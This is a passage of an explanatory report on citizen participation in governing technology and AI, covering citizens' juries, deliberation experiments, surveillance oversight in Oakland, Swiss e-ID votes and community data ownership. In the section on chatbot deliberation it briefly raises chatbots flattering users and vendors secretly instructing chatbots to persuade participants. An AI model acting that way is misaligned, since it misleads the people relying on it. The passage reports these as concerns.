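### What the witnesses thought of the jurors

Roberts and colleagues interviewed all seven witnesses about six months after the juries, and five of them again in 2015. At least three thought their job was to educate the jurors, and four doubted how much the jurors could learn. One felt he had to "dumb down" his material. None of the witnesses mentioned learning from the jurors, who may well have known more about their own towns than the witnesses did.

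Each witness considered their own evidence sound and their opponents' evidence unreliable. Some did make unsupported claims. The organisers had asked for slides in advance, but nobody sent any. A witness who misled the jury faced no consequences. Three of the seven wanted organisers to screen the evidence.

Screening would catch simple errors, but it would also let the organisers rule on disputed facts before the jurors heard them. Roberts and colleagues lean towards publishing recordings or transcripts so that outsiders can check them. Outside checks only help if corrections reach the jurors before they decide, so a gap of two or three weeks between sessions is useful. The jurors also checked evidence themselves. They concentrated on clarifying facts, and several witnesses were surprised by how demanding their questions were.

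Interviews with seven people suggest that organisers should train the witnesses as well as the jurors. An expert who thinks jurors can't follow the evidence is likely to simplify it too much or lecture them. The interviews cannot show whether witnesses changed the juries' conclusions.

### Do members follow the experts they hear first?

Researchers in Finland tested the influence of experts in March 2021, when they held an online mini-public on pandemic restrictions. The 70 people who completed the weekend were in two groups of 35. On Saturday one group questioned a professor of public law and a sociologist, while the other questioned a senior city doctor and an epidemiologist. On Sunday the groups swapped experts. The health experts tended to stress the need for effective measures, and the legal and social experts were more critical of strict rules.

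The order in which the two groups heard the experts had no clear effect on their views at the end of the weekend, so there was no clear sign that first impressions had lasted. After the first day, the group that had heard the health experts was more in favour of binding restrictions instead of recommendations, but that shift disappeared once they had heard the legal and social experts. On two other statements about policy, and on a combined measure of support for five restrictions, neither the order nor the experts' field had a clear effect.

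The design probably made deference less likely. Members wrote questions in groups of six to eight, put them to both experts and then discussed the answers, with no briefing papers or lectures. An organiser who begins with an hour-long talk can't assume the same result applies. With 35 people in each comparison group, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about two thirds of a standard deviation, which is a fairly large effect.

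The experiment tested the order in which people heard the experts, and everyone eventually heard both sides. If the weekend had ended on Saturday, the second group would have left more favourable to binding rules. This shift appeared in one of several measures, so it could be due to chance, but it suggests that leaving out a type of expert is more likely to bias the result than putting them second.

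### Do members look for the other side?

People tend to seek information that supports what they already think, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Many supporters of mini-publics hope that listening to others makes members more curious about opposing views. Researchers tested this in the Finnish city of Turku, where a citizens' panel discussed transport in the city centre to inform a city council decision. They invited 12,000 residents, and 171 took part.

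Before and after the panel, participants saw headlines of articles for and against private cars and chose which to read. Before the panel, they preferred articles that agreed with their views. Their opinions changed during the discussions, but the researchers found no evidence that this preference weakened. People with more extreme opinions showed the preference more strongly, and taking part did not reduce that link.

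The test had no proper control group, and it measured what people choose to read, not how fairly they judge the arguments they hear. A member could choose an article that supports their view at home and still listen carefully to an opponent during the discussion. But organisers shouldn't rely on members to find the opposing case for themselves.

This complicates the ranking of ways to choose witnesses. Members who name all their own witnesses may choose people who agree with them, as Roberts and colleagues acknowledge, and may not know enough at the start to see who is missing. It seems better for the advisory group to guarantee a few strong speakers on each side for the first day, and for members then to choose further witnesses to fill the gaps they have noticed. If members on each side of the issue voted separately, the majority couldn't fill all the extra places.

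### Is it the information or the discussion?

A mini-public combines information, time, expert speakers and conversation. If reading alone changed people's opinions as much, a county could send a good briefing paper to thousands of residents instead of paying for an assembly.

*Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change* (O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter, 2012) compared people in Ireland who deliberated with people who only received papers. The researchers surveyed 1,200 people by telephone and invited 160 of those who were interested to a weekend in 2011, part of a pilot for a national citizens' assembly. Of those invited, 100 came. Others who were interested but couldn't commit to the weekend agreed to receive the papers on one of its topics, how to close the government's budget deficit, and the researchers interviewed 101 of them again. About 400 other people answered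 both surveys without receiving anything.

| Opinion | Deliberated | Papers only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a property tax | 58% → 40% | 53%, no significant change | 59%, no significant change |
| For water charges | 62% → 85% | No significant change | 49% → 54% |
| Against selling state assets | 49% → 91% | 53% → 49% | 50% → 46% |
| For cutting spending | 66% → 74% | 61% → 66% | 63% → 68% |
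| Against raising taxes | 64% → 49% | 61%, no significant change | 69%, no significant change |

The table shows almost no average effect from reading, but opposite changes can cancel out in an average. If ten readers turn against a tax and ten others start to support it, the average can stay the same. O'Malley and colleagues therefore also measured how far each person moved in either direction. By this measure, the deliberators changed more on seven of eight questions, but the difference was statistically significant on only two, the sale of state assets and student fees.

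The two expert speakers had agreed on both of those questions. Both groups received papers by these experts, but only the deliberators heard them speak and could question them. The 42-point swing against selling state assets may have come from good arguments at the tables, or from trust in two experts who said the same thing. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it compares reading at home with an entire weekend. Separating them would have required another group that listened to the experts and then went home without discussing what they heard.

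O'Malley and colleagues did not assign people to the groups at random. Those who came were more interested in politics from the start, and nobody knows how many of the others read their papers. Earlier studies had suggested the opposite of what O'Malley and colleagues found. In a citizens' jury of only 12 people, with no control group, the political scientists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer found that opinions changed most during the information phase, before the formal discussion.

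An American experiment dealt with some of these problems. Between August and October 2017, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, recruited constituents of two Republican senators, Mike Crapo of Idaho and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, to consider immigration reform. They assigned people at random to one of three conditions and analysed answers from 402 of them:

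- 198 people discussed the policies by text chat, in 39 groups of two to nine people, with a moderator.
- 102 people deliberated alone. They went through the same information and the same trade-offs on screens that they couldn't rush.
- 102 people had access to the same information but could skip it.

The researchers then asked 41 questions about the session, the issue and politics, and converted each answer to a scale from 0 to 100. People who deliberated alone scored 3.3 points higher on average than people who could skip the material, and those who deliberated in a group scored 5.8 points higher. Most of the extra benefit came from how people felt about the experience. Group discussion improved attitudes to the session by 10 points, compared with 4 for deliberating alone, and raised people's sense of having changed their minds by 9 points, compared with 5.

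Factual knowledge followed a different pattern. People who deliberated alone scored 7 percentage points higher on a six-question quiz, which is less than half a question, and people in groups scored 4 points higher. The difference between the two could be due to chance. The group sessions lasted 45 minutes to an hour, while the individual version took 10 to 20 minutes, so guided study taught people at least as much in less time. Talking longer may also explain part of the groups' greater satisfaction.

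People were more likely to miss a scheduled chat than a survey they could take at any time, so some differences between the groups remained despite random assignment. Minozzi and colleagues used statistical weights to correct for differences in the characteristics they had measured. About 81% of the participants had a college degree. The researchers found no sign that people without a degree, people who weren't white or people who dislike conflict benefited less from discussion, though the sample was too small to rule out moderate differences. They think the benefits may justify the expense of bringing people together, but say the costs could plausibly outweigh them.

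O'Malley and colleagues tracked opinions on policy, while Minozzi and colleagues asked people whether they felt they had changed their minds. Reading also appeared to have a much weaker effect in Ireland, where people could leave the papers unopened, than in the American experiment, which used timed screens. Together, the experiments suggest that mailing people a briefing paper does very little, that guided study is enough to teach basic facts, and that people get more out of the exercise when they can talk. A county could use a short guided course to prepare many residents for a survey, but it would still need a group to work out recommendations, because people studying alone can't negotiate with each other.

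### Teaching people about AI

In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, whose founder James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll, used the format for AI regulation. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* concerned the Colorado Consumer AI Act, a state law on software that helps make decisions about people. The 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed consumer rights, the legal duties of companies that develop or use such software, and AI in the workplace, healthcare and housing. The organisers compared the results with control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado.

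The control groups help separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of the news. If a scandal about hiring software had broken that month, it would probably have changed opinions among both participants and controls. With samples this size, when support for a proposal is near 50%, the two groups' final answers have to differ by about 9 percentage points nationally, and 18 in Colorado, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Measuring how each person changed can be more precise. The poll tests all parts of the process together, so a change in opinion could come from the briefing papers, the experts or the other participants.

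The subject is also harder to teach than a property tax. The Colorado law dealt with predictive algorithms, such as those that score applicants for jobs, loans or flats, and not with generative AI. A participant who knows AI only from chatbots first has to learn the difference. Otherwise they may judge a rule on tenant screening by their experience with ChatGPT.

Briefing papers on AI also go out of date quickly. In May 2026 the Colorado legislature rewrote the law and delayed it again. According to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026), companies and governments would no longer have to disclose how their AI systems help make important decisions, but would only have to tell people that they were using AI and offer a chance to appeal. Someone who supported "disclosure" in October 2025 might have wanted either version, so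 the poll's results can't simply be applied to the new law.

The rewrite also shows how hard it is to write a neutral briefing paper. The Colorado Sun calls the new law both a compromise and watered down. Under what appears to be the same bill, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, consumers would get a plain-language description of the system's role within 30 days of a decision that goes against them. They could also have wrong data corrected and ask for a human to review the decision. A briefing paper could make the law sound like a defeat for consumers by describing only the lost disclosure duties, or like a victory by describing only these rights. An advisory group that included both consumer advocates and companies would probably insist that the paper cover both, and that it compare the new law with the old one and with having no law.

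### AI as the teacher

Some organisers now use AI to do part of the teaching or moderating. The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) reports that DELiberationIO, a platform built by Stanford and MIT researchers, went into use in city proceedings in Washington, D.C., in July 2025. Its chatbot questions users about their views in a Socratic dialogue. Such a tool can give every participant patient tutoring at little cost. But because each conversation is private, opponents can't object to what the chatbot says, as they could if a witness said it to the whole room.

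Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tested whether talking to a chatbot changes opinions in the same way a deliberative poll does. They took 65 proposals from four Stanford polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each one of 12 topics and one of six language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the rest, a control group, talked to it about travel. The discussions lasted about 10 minutes on average.

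About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals. Proposals that had gained support in the original polls also tended to gain support after the chats. This pattern was statistically significant for both sets of proposals and did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants rated some much more accurate or enjoyable than others.

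In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points, but after the chats it was practically unchanged. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out, although the difference from the control group was not quite significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a person with opposing views is less likely to do. If they are right, people could learn the facts of an issue from a chatbot but miss hearing their views challenged, which is one of the main reasons for bringing them together in person.

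Reassuringly, when people in the experiment had an ordinary conversation about policy with these models, any changes in their opinions were in directions related to those of a careful public process. But the experiment does not show that a chatbot is safe to use in an assembly, for several reasons.

A correlation can miss a uniform bias. Suppose that deliberation moves support for three proposals by +1, 0 and −1 points, and that a chatbot moves it by +2, +1 and 0. The two sets of changes correlate perfectly, but the chatbot raises support for every proposal by one point more than deliberation does. That bias would matter a great deal if all three proposals loosened the rules for AI companies. More than half of the 65 proposals concerned chatbots, so the models were advising people on rules for products like themselves. Hewitt and colleagues say that differences from the polls deserve particular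 concern when they benefit the company that makes the model.

The benchmark also inherits any bias in the polls. If experts wrote a slanted briefing paper in 2021 and a model repeats that slant, the two will agree. Hewitt and colleagues accept that nobody can select briefing material from a completely neutral position, and they warn against training models to match the polls. They add that similar changes in opinion may happen in quite different ways. The experiment also didn't include people who only read a briefing paper, so it can't show whether the conversation added anything to the information in it.

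Finally, the researchers set up the models as discussion partners. They note that the shifts were modest compared with those in earlier research where models were told to persuade. An agency or a vendor could give a chatbot such instructions without the participants knowing, and newer models may behave differently from these six. The result therefore applies to these models with these instructions, and organisers would have to repeat the test whenever either changed.

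In another experiment, reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on an issue with an AI guide before they met in groups, while others did a fixed exercise or had no such preparation. From start to finish, opinions moved by almost the same amount in all three conditions (0.73 points with the AI, 0.76 with the fixed exercise and 0.79 in the control group), and the direction did not differ. With the AI guide, more of the change took place before the group met. The similar overall changes are decent evidence that this guide did not steer people, but they also mean that a simple exercise left opinions in about the same place. An organiser would need some other benefit, such as a better discussion, to justify using the AI.

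*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) suggests that testing a briefing paper on simulated citizens before giving it to real ones would mislead organisers. The paper compares language models with the participants in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers based each simulated citizen on a real survey respondent and had them debate in 83 groups of six. The simulated citizens matched neither the real panel's opinions at the start nor the way those opinions changed. Letting them debate did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than having each one reason alone.

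Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. A sensible place to start would be to extend the existing safeguards. An advisory group could review the chatbot's instructions the way it reviews a briefing paper, test the chatbot with hostile questions before the assembly begins, and check a sample of conversations if members consent. A county should also make sure its AI tutor doesn't come from the company whose emergency-call software the jury is judging.

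## Where do citizens share or hold the decision?

Citizens share or hold a decision only when a contract, a law, a binding vote or ownership requires the institution to get their agreement. Otherwise, a council can ignore the report from a citizens' assembly.

### Partnership: a food charity's allocation rule

Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, drive surplus food from shops and canteens to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Its dispatchers used to decide by hand where each donation went, sometimes more than 100 a day, and often chose whichever recipient was convenient. A fifth of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software to suggest recipients, so someone had to decide how many extra miles volunteers should drive to reach a poorer neighbourhood.

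In WeBuildAI, a 2019 project, university researchers asked people involved in a charity to decide who should get its donations. The 23 participants were three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which of the two should get a donation. The recipients differed on eight factors, such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation.

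Software then looked for the weights that best explained each person's choices. It gave every recipient a score:

score = weight 1 × travel time + weight 2 × poverty rate + … and so on for the other factors

The software modeled people as usually picking the recipient with the higher score, but picking the lower-scoring one more often when the two scores were close. Someone who often accepted a long drive to reach a poor area would get a large positive weight on poverty and a small negative one on travel time.

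Participants could also write a scoring rule. Of the 15 who finished the process, ten preferred the model learned from their choices and five preferred the rule they had written. The two methods could bring out different priorities in the same person. One staff member emphasized poverty and income when writing a rule, but travel time when comparing pairs.

For each donation, all the models rank the available recipients, and the software combines the rankings with the Borda rule. With three recipients, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place 0. The groups did not have equal influence. The researchers asked participants how much each group's opinion should count, and the average answer gave staff 46 votes out of 100, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Suppose that everyone within a group agrees on how to rank three pantries:

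| Group | Votes | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A, B, C | 92 | 46 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | C, B, A | 0 | 24 | 48 |
| Volunteers | 19 | B, A, C | 19 | 38 | 0 |
| Donors | 11 | B, C, A | 0 | 22 | 11 |
| Total | 100 | | 111 | 130 | 59 |

Pantry B wins with only 30 first-place votes, because no group ranks it last. The staff have the most votes but don't get their first choice.

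The three staff members still had about 15 votes each, while each person from a recipient organisation had three. Participants chose this split, mostly because staff knew the whole operation. Eight people left before they could check their models, which kept voting for them. The people who eat the food had no vote, and pantry staff spoke for them instead. The researchers reasoned that these clients rarely know how food reaches a pantry, and the charity had no contact details for them.

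The researchers ran the combined rule on 1,760 past donations. Inequality in the number of donations each organisation received fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42 under the rule, on a scale where 0 means that every organisation gets the same number and 100 means that one gets them all. The median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The simulation accounted for opening hours and types of food, but a real pantry might have turned a donation down.

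In practice, a dispatcher saw the top twelve suggestions and made the choice, and nothing obliged the charity to keep the rule. The charity's software platform later released a tool that ranks recipients by distance and by how long they have gone without a donation. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* credits research with Carnegie Mellon University for the choice of factors but mentions no voting by volunteers, donors or recipients. The tool left out local food insecurity, which participants had wanted to count, because the data had gaps. WeBuildAI was a partnership while people were designing the rule, but never in Arnstein's full sense, which requires ground rules that neither side can change alone.

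### Can a shared formula shut out a minority?

Unlike voters who lose an election and may win the next one, people who lose a vote on a formula lose again every time the software runs. To address this, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose in *The End Justifies the Mean* that a group making up 20% of the voters should agree with the formula on at least 20% of all pairs of cases over the long run.

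Averaging everyone's weights is the obvious method, but it can fail badly. Each person's weights can be represented as an arrow whose direction shows their priorities. Suppose 80% of people share one arrow and 20% share a nearly opposite one, 170 degrees away. If all directions are equally common among the cases, two sets of weights agree on a share of pairs equal to 1 − angle ÷ 180, where the angle is the one between their arrows.

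| How to combine the arrows | Angle from the majority's arrow | Pairs on which the majority agrees | Pairs on which the minority agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 3° | 98% | 7% |
| Angular mean | 34° | 81% | 24% |

An ordinary average adds the arrows together, so the minority's arrow, which points nearly opposite to the majority's, shortens the majority's arrow but hardly turns it. The angular mean picks the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's arrows. Here, 20% of the voters turn the result 20% of the way towards their own arrow. Baharav and colleagues prove that, for this idealised kind of data, the angular mean gives every group at least its proportional share.

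They also tested several methods on real preferences, including those from WeBuildAI. People's views in these datasets were similar enough that every method met the standard. When they selected people who disagreed more, the angular mean did much better than the ordinary average and often better than Borda. A more flexible voting method did better still, but its results can't be written as one fixed set of weights, which makes it harder to explain to the people it ranks. The charity could therefore have used almost any method, but a city that wanted residents to set priorities for police patrols would have to choose more carefully.

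No way of combining votes helps if people don't have a clear preference. For *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) worked for two years with 30 community organisations in Montréal on an AI model that generates images of public spaces. The organisations' ideas produced six criteria, and Mushkani adjusted the model using 37,710 comparisons that participants made between images. In a later workshop, residents preferred the adjusted model in 700 judgements and the original in 300, but had no preference in 1,100. Reporting only that the adjusted model won 70% of the judgements that expressed a preference would be accurate but would hide the most common answer. Mushkani argues that neutral answers call for more discussion and that software should not force them into a ranking.

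### Delegated power: Oakland's privacy commission

More than 20 American jurisdictions have passed laws on how police acquire and use surveillance technology, a model campaigners call "Community Control Over Police Surveillance". Some cities have appointed residents to a commission that reviews each request. One of the best known is the Privacy Advisory Commission in Oakland, California. It spent 18 months developing the city's law, which the council passed unanimously in May 2018, according to the City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance*.

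The commission only advises. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) lays down the procedure:

1. Staff tell the commission's chair before they apply for money or invite bids for a new surveillance tool.
2. They submit a policy for its use and a public report on its likely impact, cost, alternatives and record elsewhere.
3. The commission recommends that the council adopt, change or reject the policy. If it takes longer than 90 days, staff can go to the council without its advice.
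4. The council considers the advice at a public meeting. It may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil rights, and that no cheaper or less intrusive option would work as well.
5. Staff report on the tool every year, and the council decides again whether the benefits outweigh the costs. If they don't, the city must stop using it.

The commission does control some smaller matters. For example, when the city reviewed the tools it already had, the commission decided which ones posed the greatest threat to civil liberties and should be reviewed first. The ordinance also gives power to residents who aren't on the commission. Anyone can sue over a violation, and a person the city has unlawfully tracked can claim at least $1,000 or $100 a day, whichever is greater. The city may not use facial recognition or predictive policing at all.

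In 2025, the police asked to expand their network of Flock Safety licence plate cameras. The commission voted 4–2 against the plan in October. Two members, Brian Hofer and Sean Everhart, then resigned over what they saw as a growing emphasis on mass surveillance, Local News Matters reported. In November, Hofer sued the city, alleging that the police had not complied with the rules, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate reader contract* (2025). A council committee split 2–2 the same week. Another committee then sent an amended plan straight to the full council, although many people had expected it to return to the first committee.

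The council approved the plan 7–1 in December after hearing 145 speakers. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, describes a two-year contract worth $2.25 million for 290 plate readers, 40 new movable cameras and links to private cameras. Before the vote, two council members added a schedule of five independent audits and rules against sharing data with agencies outside California. One of them, Rowena Brown, voted for the plan after voting against it in committee. The commission had also raised privacy concerns and may have contributed to these safeguards, but so may the activists and speakers.

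A council can have good reasons to overrule its privacy commission. The commission's job is to focus on privacy, while the council is also responsible for dealing with crime. The police credited the existing cameras with 98 arrests since July 2024. But the law lets the council itself judge whether a tool's benefits outweigh its costs, so a majority that wants the tool can usually find that they do.

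Nobody seems to have counted how often councils overrule such commissions. A count would also be hard to interpret. Few overrides could mean that a commission is influential, so staff withdraw proposals they expect it to oppose, or that it has stopped objecting because the council never listens.

The commission can also advise only on the information it receives. In 2021, a council committee ordered the police to hand over reports and audits on their license plate readers. The Oaklandside's *Some question whether Oakland's privacy commission is working* (2021) reports that months later, the police had still not produced everything the commission wanted. The commission has continued to meet since the resignations, and the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Draft Meeting Minutes* (2026) show five members voting in June.

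Oakland's law is stronger than most. Fidler (2020), in *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, found that seven of the 14 places were actively overseeing police technology, four were not, and the rest were too new or too hard to check. In eight of the 14, residents had at least a limited right to sue. Lawfare, a site on law and security, describes four other cities where police opposition helped to stop such a law early on. San Diego passed one, but its exemptions worried the councillor who had sponsored it, according to Cities Today.

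Oakland's commission sits at placation on Arnstein's ladder, though it has far better access to information than the committees she described. It would have delegated power only if the council could not simply override its rejections. The name "community control" therefore overstates citizens' power under these laws, which mostly give control to the city council.

### Citizen control by vote: Switzerland and San Francisco

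Swiss citizens can veto a national law. If 50,000 of them sign a petition within 100 days of the law's publication, the law goes to a binding referendum. Citizens have twice forced a referendum on electronic identity, a digital equivalent of an identity card.

| | Law of 2021 | Law of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the e-ID | Mainly private companies, after the state confirms a person's identity | The state |
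| Where the data is | With the company, which handles each login | On the holder's own phone |
| What a shop learns | The data the user agrees to share | Only what it needs, for example that a buyer is over 18 |
| Result | 64.4% against | 50.4% in favour |

Opponents of the first law campaigned mainly against letting companies issue an official identity. Three days after voters rejected the law in March 2021, all the groups in parliament proposed an e-ID issued by the state. The government asked for public comments on possible designs before it drafted a new law. Opponents forced a vote on the new law too, and it passed in September 2025 by only about 21,000 votes.

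This is the clearest case of citizens changing a technology's design by voting on it. The 2021 vote blocked one design, and the next design removed the feature that opponents had attacked most, the role of private companies. But voters wrote neither design and couldn't give reasons on the ballot, so parliament had to guess from the campaign why they had rejected the first. It was probably right about that feature, yet almost half the voters still rejected the new design. Some of them may have objected to any e-ID, however it was designed.

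San Francisco's voters used the same kind of power to reduce oversight. A 2019 city law required the elected Board of Supervisors to approve surveillance technology before the police could use it. In March 2024, about 54% of voters backed Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed had put on the ballot. It lets the police use a new tool for up to a year before submitting a policy for it to the board.

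This vote counts as citizen control, the top rung, because citizens took the final decision. It also left residents with less say afterwards, since their representatives now review some tools only after the police have used them for months. The proposition combined this change with looser rules on car chases and less paperwork for officers, so voters who wanted less paperwork but more oversight could not vote for that combination. The people who write a ballot question have much the same influence as those who set the remit of a citizens' assembly.

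Residents have also begun to use local votes against data centres. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a developer was already building a large one, residents petitioned for a rule requiring the city to hold a public vote before offering major tax support to big projects. The proposal went on the ballot in April 2026, but even if it passed, it could not stop that data centre. Such votes can give residents power over the land and tax money a developer needs, but not over what the data centre's computers will do.

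### Citizen control by ownership: Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to several Māori tribes, or *iwi*. It had decades of recordings in the Māori language and wanted software to transcribe them. In 2018, it invited people to read phrases aloud, and about 2,500 of them produced more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. Te Hiku trained its own speech recognition model on the recordings and declined to sell them to foreign companies. It lets others use the data only under a licence that is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and requires that Māori benefit.

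Te Hiku has an owner's legal right to refuse access to the recordings, so even a wealthy company has to negotiate for them. The people who read the phrases don't vote on each licence, but rely on an organisation that answers to the *iwi*. The community therefore controls the recordings through an institution that people trust, and makes few decisions as a whole.

Owning recordings doesn't stop others from building a similar model with other data. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on a huge amount of audio from the internet, including over a thousand hours in Māori. Te Hiku objected publicly, but owning its recordings gave it no say over Whisper.

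Mushkani and colleagues argue that because AI models depend on what whole communities have written, said and recorded, communities should own and manage that data together, for example through local data trusts. This would work best for scarce data, such as recordings of a language with few speakers. A neighbourhood that withdrew its English text from the internet would hardly affect a large language model, so it would have little bargaining power.

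Contributing to a system also gives people much less power than owning it. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes AI systems built from components supplied by many different people. It argues that these people have a legitimate claim to a say in how the whole system is used, and suggests they could vote by a method like WeBuildAI's. But so far the researchers have assembled and run the systems themselves. They also mention weighting decisions by contribution, which would suit a company with shareholders better than a democracy, because whoever had the most data and computers would get the most votes.

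### Is participation empty without legal rights?

Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, argue that participation does not empower people as long as developers can decide whom to invite and which suggestions to use. They compare this with living under a kind dictator, who may treat people well but can stop at any time. On this view, the dependence itself is wrong, even if nobody abuses it. WeBuildAI fits the argument well, because the charity was generous with its participants but they had no way to keep their votes in the software.

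Maas and Moreno Inglés's first remedy is to give participation "teeth". The law would require developers to work with an independent person or body, trained for the purpose, who advises on whom to include and checks what happens to participants' input. Developers would have to disclose what participants told them and what they did about it, and participants could contest the result. The EU's AI Act falls well short of this, because it says companies should involve outsiders "when relevant" or "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to the companies. Maas and Moreno Inglés don't want a law that lists exactly whom to invite, because even two hospitals in the same country may need different people.

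These duties would help, but mostly by making the promises of consultation enforceable. Oakland already has independent review, public documents and a right to sue, but its council still bought the cameras. Maas and Moreno Inglés write that real control would include being able to refuse a system altogether. Their legal proposals don't provide for this, although the Swiss referendum and Te Hiku's ownership of its data do.

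Their second remedy addresses economic power. A few corporations own most of the computing power that AI needs, so even well-protected participants can only react to what those companies choose to build. Maas and Moreno Inglés suggest exploring cooperatives owned by their workers and users, and public ownership at the smallest scale that works, whether local, regional, national or global. They admit that nobody has a clear plan for achieving this. A cooperative could plausibly own a food charity's matching software, but it is much harder to see one paying for a frontier model.

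The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects the assumption that citizens should take part in decisions about AI. He argues that participation takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification, such as the need to control coercive power. He also argues that AI does not create new coercion. If a court or welfare office uses software, the coercion comes from the court or office, which democratic institutions should already control. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that hospitals, banks and courts now rely on AI so heavily that people cannot opt out, which is coercive in a wider sense.

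That reply supports democratic control of AI in general, but it doesn't show that affected people should help design AI systems. People can't opt out of the electricity grid either, and most are content for elected governments to regulate it without asking residents to help design power stations. The case for involving affected people in design is stronger where elected bodies don't examine the systems closely, as with the welfare software whose error rate nobody tracked.

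### Objections to citizen control

How much technical knowledge citizens need to decide on technology depends partly on the question. Swiss voters did not have to judge the cryptography of the e-ID to decide whether a company or the state should issue it. WeBuildAI's participants could weigh eight factors sensibly, but the same method would probably not work for a model with hundreds. Critics doubt that ordinary people know enough, but elected politicians often don't either. The digital rights group EFF recommends commissions like Oakland's partly to help councillors who lack technical knowledge.

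The complaint that citizen control is slow is stronger. WeBuildAI took a year to produce one formula, and the Swiss waited four and a half years between their two votes. Oakland limits the delay with its 90-day deadline and lets staff use an unapproved tool in an emergency, as long as they report it afterwards and normally return it within seven days. Those rules seem to handle the problem better than San Francisco's, which let the police use any new tool for a year, even when there is no emergency. A three-month delay matters little for cameras under a two-year contract, but it matters more for a security flaw that someone has to fix today.

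A majority can also vote for a technology whose harms fall on a minority. Proportional methods like the angular mean don't solve this, because a 20% share of influence over the formula doesn't protect a person from wrongful police stops. Individual rights that no vote can remove, such as the right to sue in Oakland, work better. Making a technology voluntary can also help. The 49.6% who voted against the Swiss e-ID can keep using a plastic card because the e-ID is optional, but nobody can opt out of a licence-plate camera on a public road.

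Accountability is probably the best argument for letting a commission advise and a council decide. Voters in a referendum don't answer to anyone for the result, and residents can't vote out an appointed commission. Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network* (2025) names the seven council members who overruled the commission, so residents can vote against them at the next election. The argument holds only if council members answer mainly to residents. In the four cities where police opposition helped to stop a surveillance law, they seem to have paid at least as much attention to the police chief.

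People who control a decision may still depend on a company to carry it out. Oakland voids any secrecy clause that conflicts with its surveillance law, but Fidler found that only three of the 14 places banned secrecy agreements with vendors. Even an open contract can't guarantee how a product behaves. Mountain View, also in California, decided to end its contract with Flock after an audit found that federal agencies could access its camera data without the police department's knowledge. Mushkani suggests that cities write audit rights and expiry dates into their contracts, so that a system has to be approved again. Te Hiku avoided most of this dependence by building its own model, though it still had to buy the chips.

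## Can the public steer AI companies and frontier AI?

A few companies decide how to build frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and their decisions affect people almost everywhere. Those people have no vote on who runs the companies, whereas Oakland's residents can vote out council members who buy cameras they don't want. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, as the political theorist Hélène Landemore notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, and no electorate matches that group. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, calls this a "political community deficit", because no democratic body has the authority to set the principles that govern how AI behaves.

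Companies that consult the public also have no general legal duty to respond to the comments they receive, whereas American agencies do when they make binding rules. An AI company can run a consultation and then carry on as before.

Decisions about AI can include how much risk other people should bear. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's agency. Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Governments often let companies expose people to risks, but for cars or medicines they first set rules on what counts as safe enough.

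### Collective Constitutional AI, step by step

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which researches public input into technology, tested whether members of the public could write the rules for a chatbot. Anthropic was already training its Claude models with a method called constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, the "constitution". During training, a model compares possible answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Those choices become the feedback that shapes the final model, so changing the principles can change how it behaves.

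Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how they replaced the company's list with one from the public:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not balance the group by race, because the survey company's tools did not track it. They also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends.
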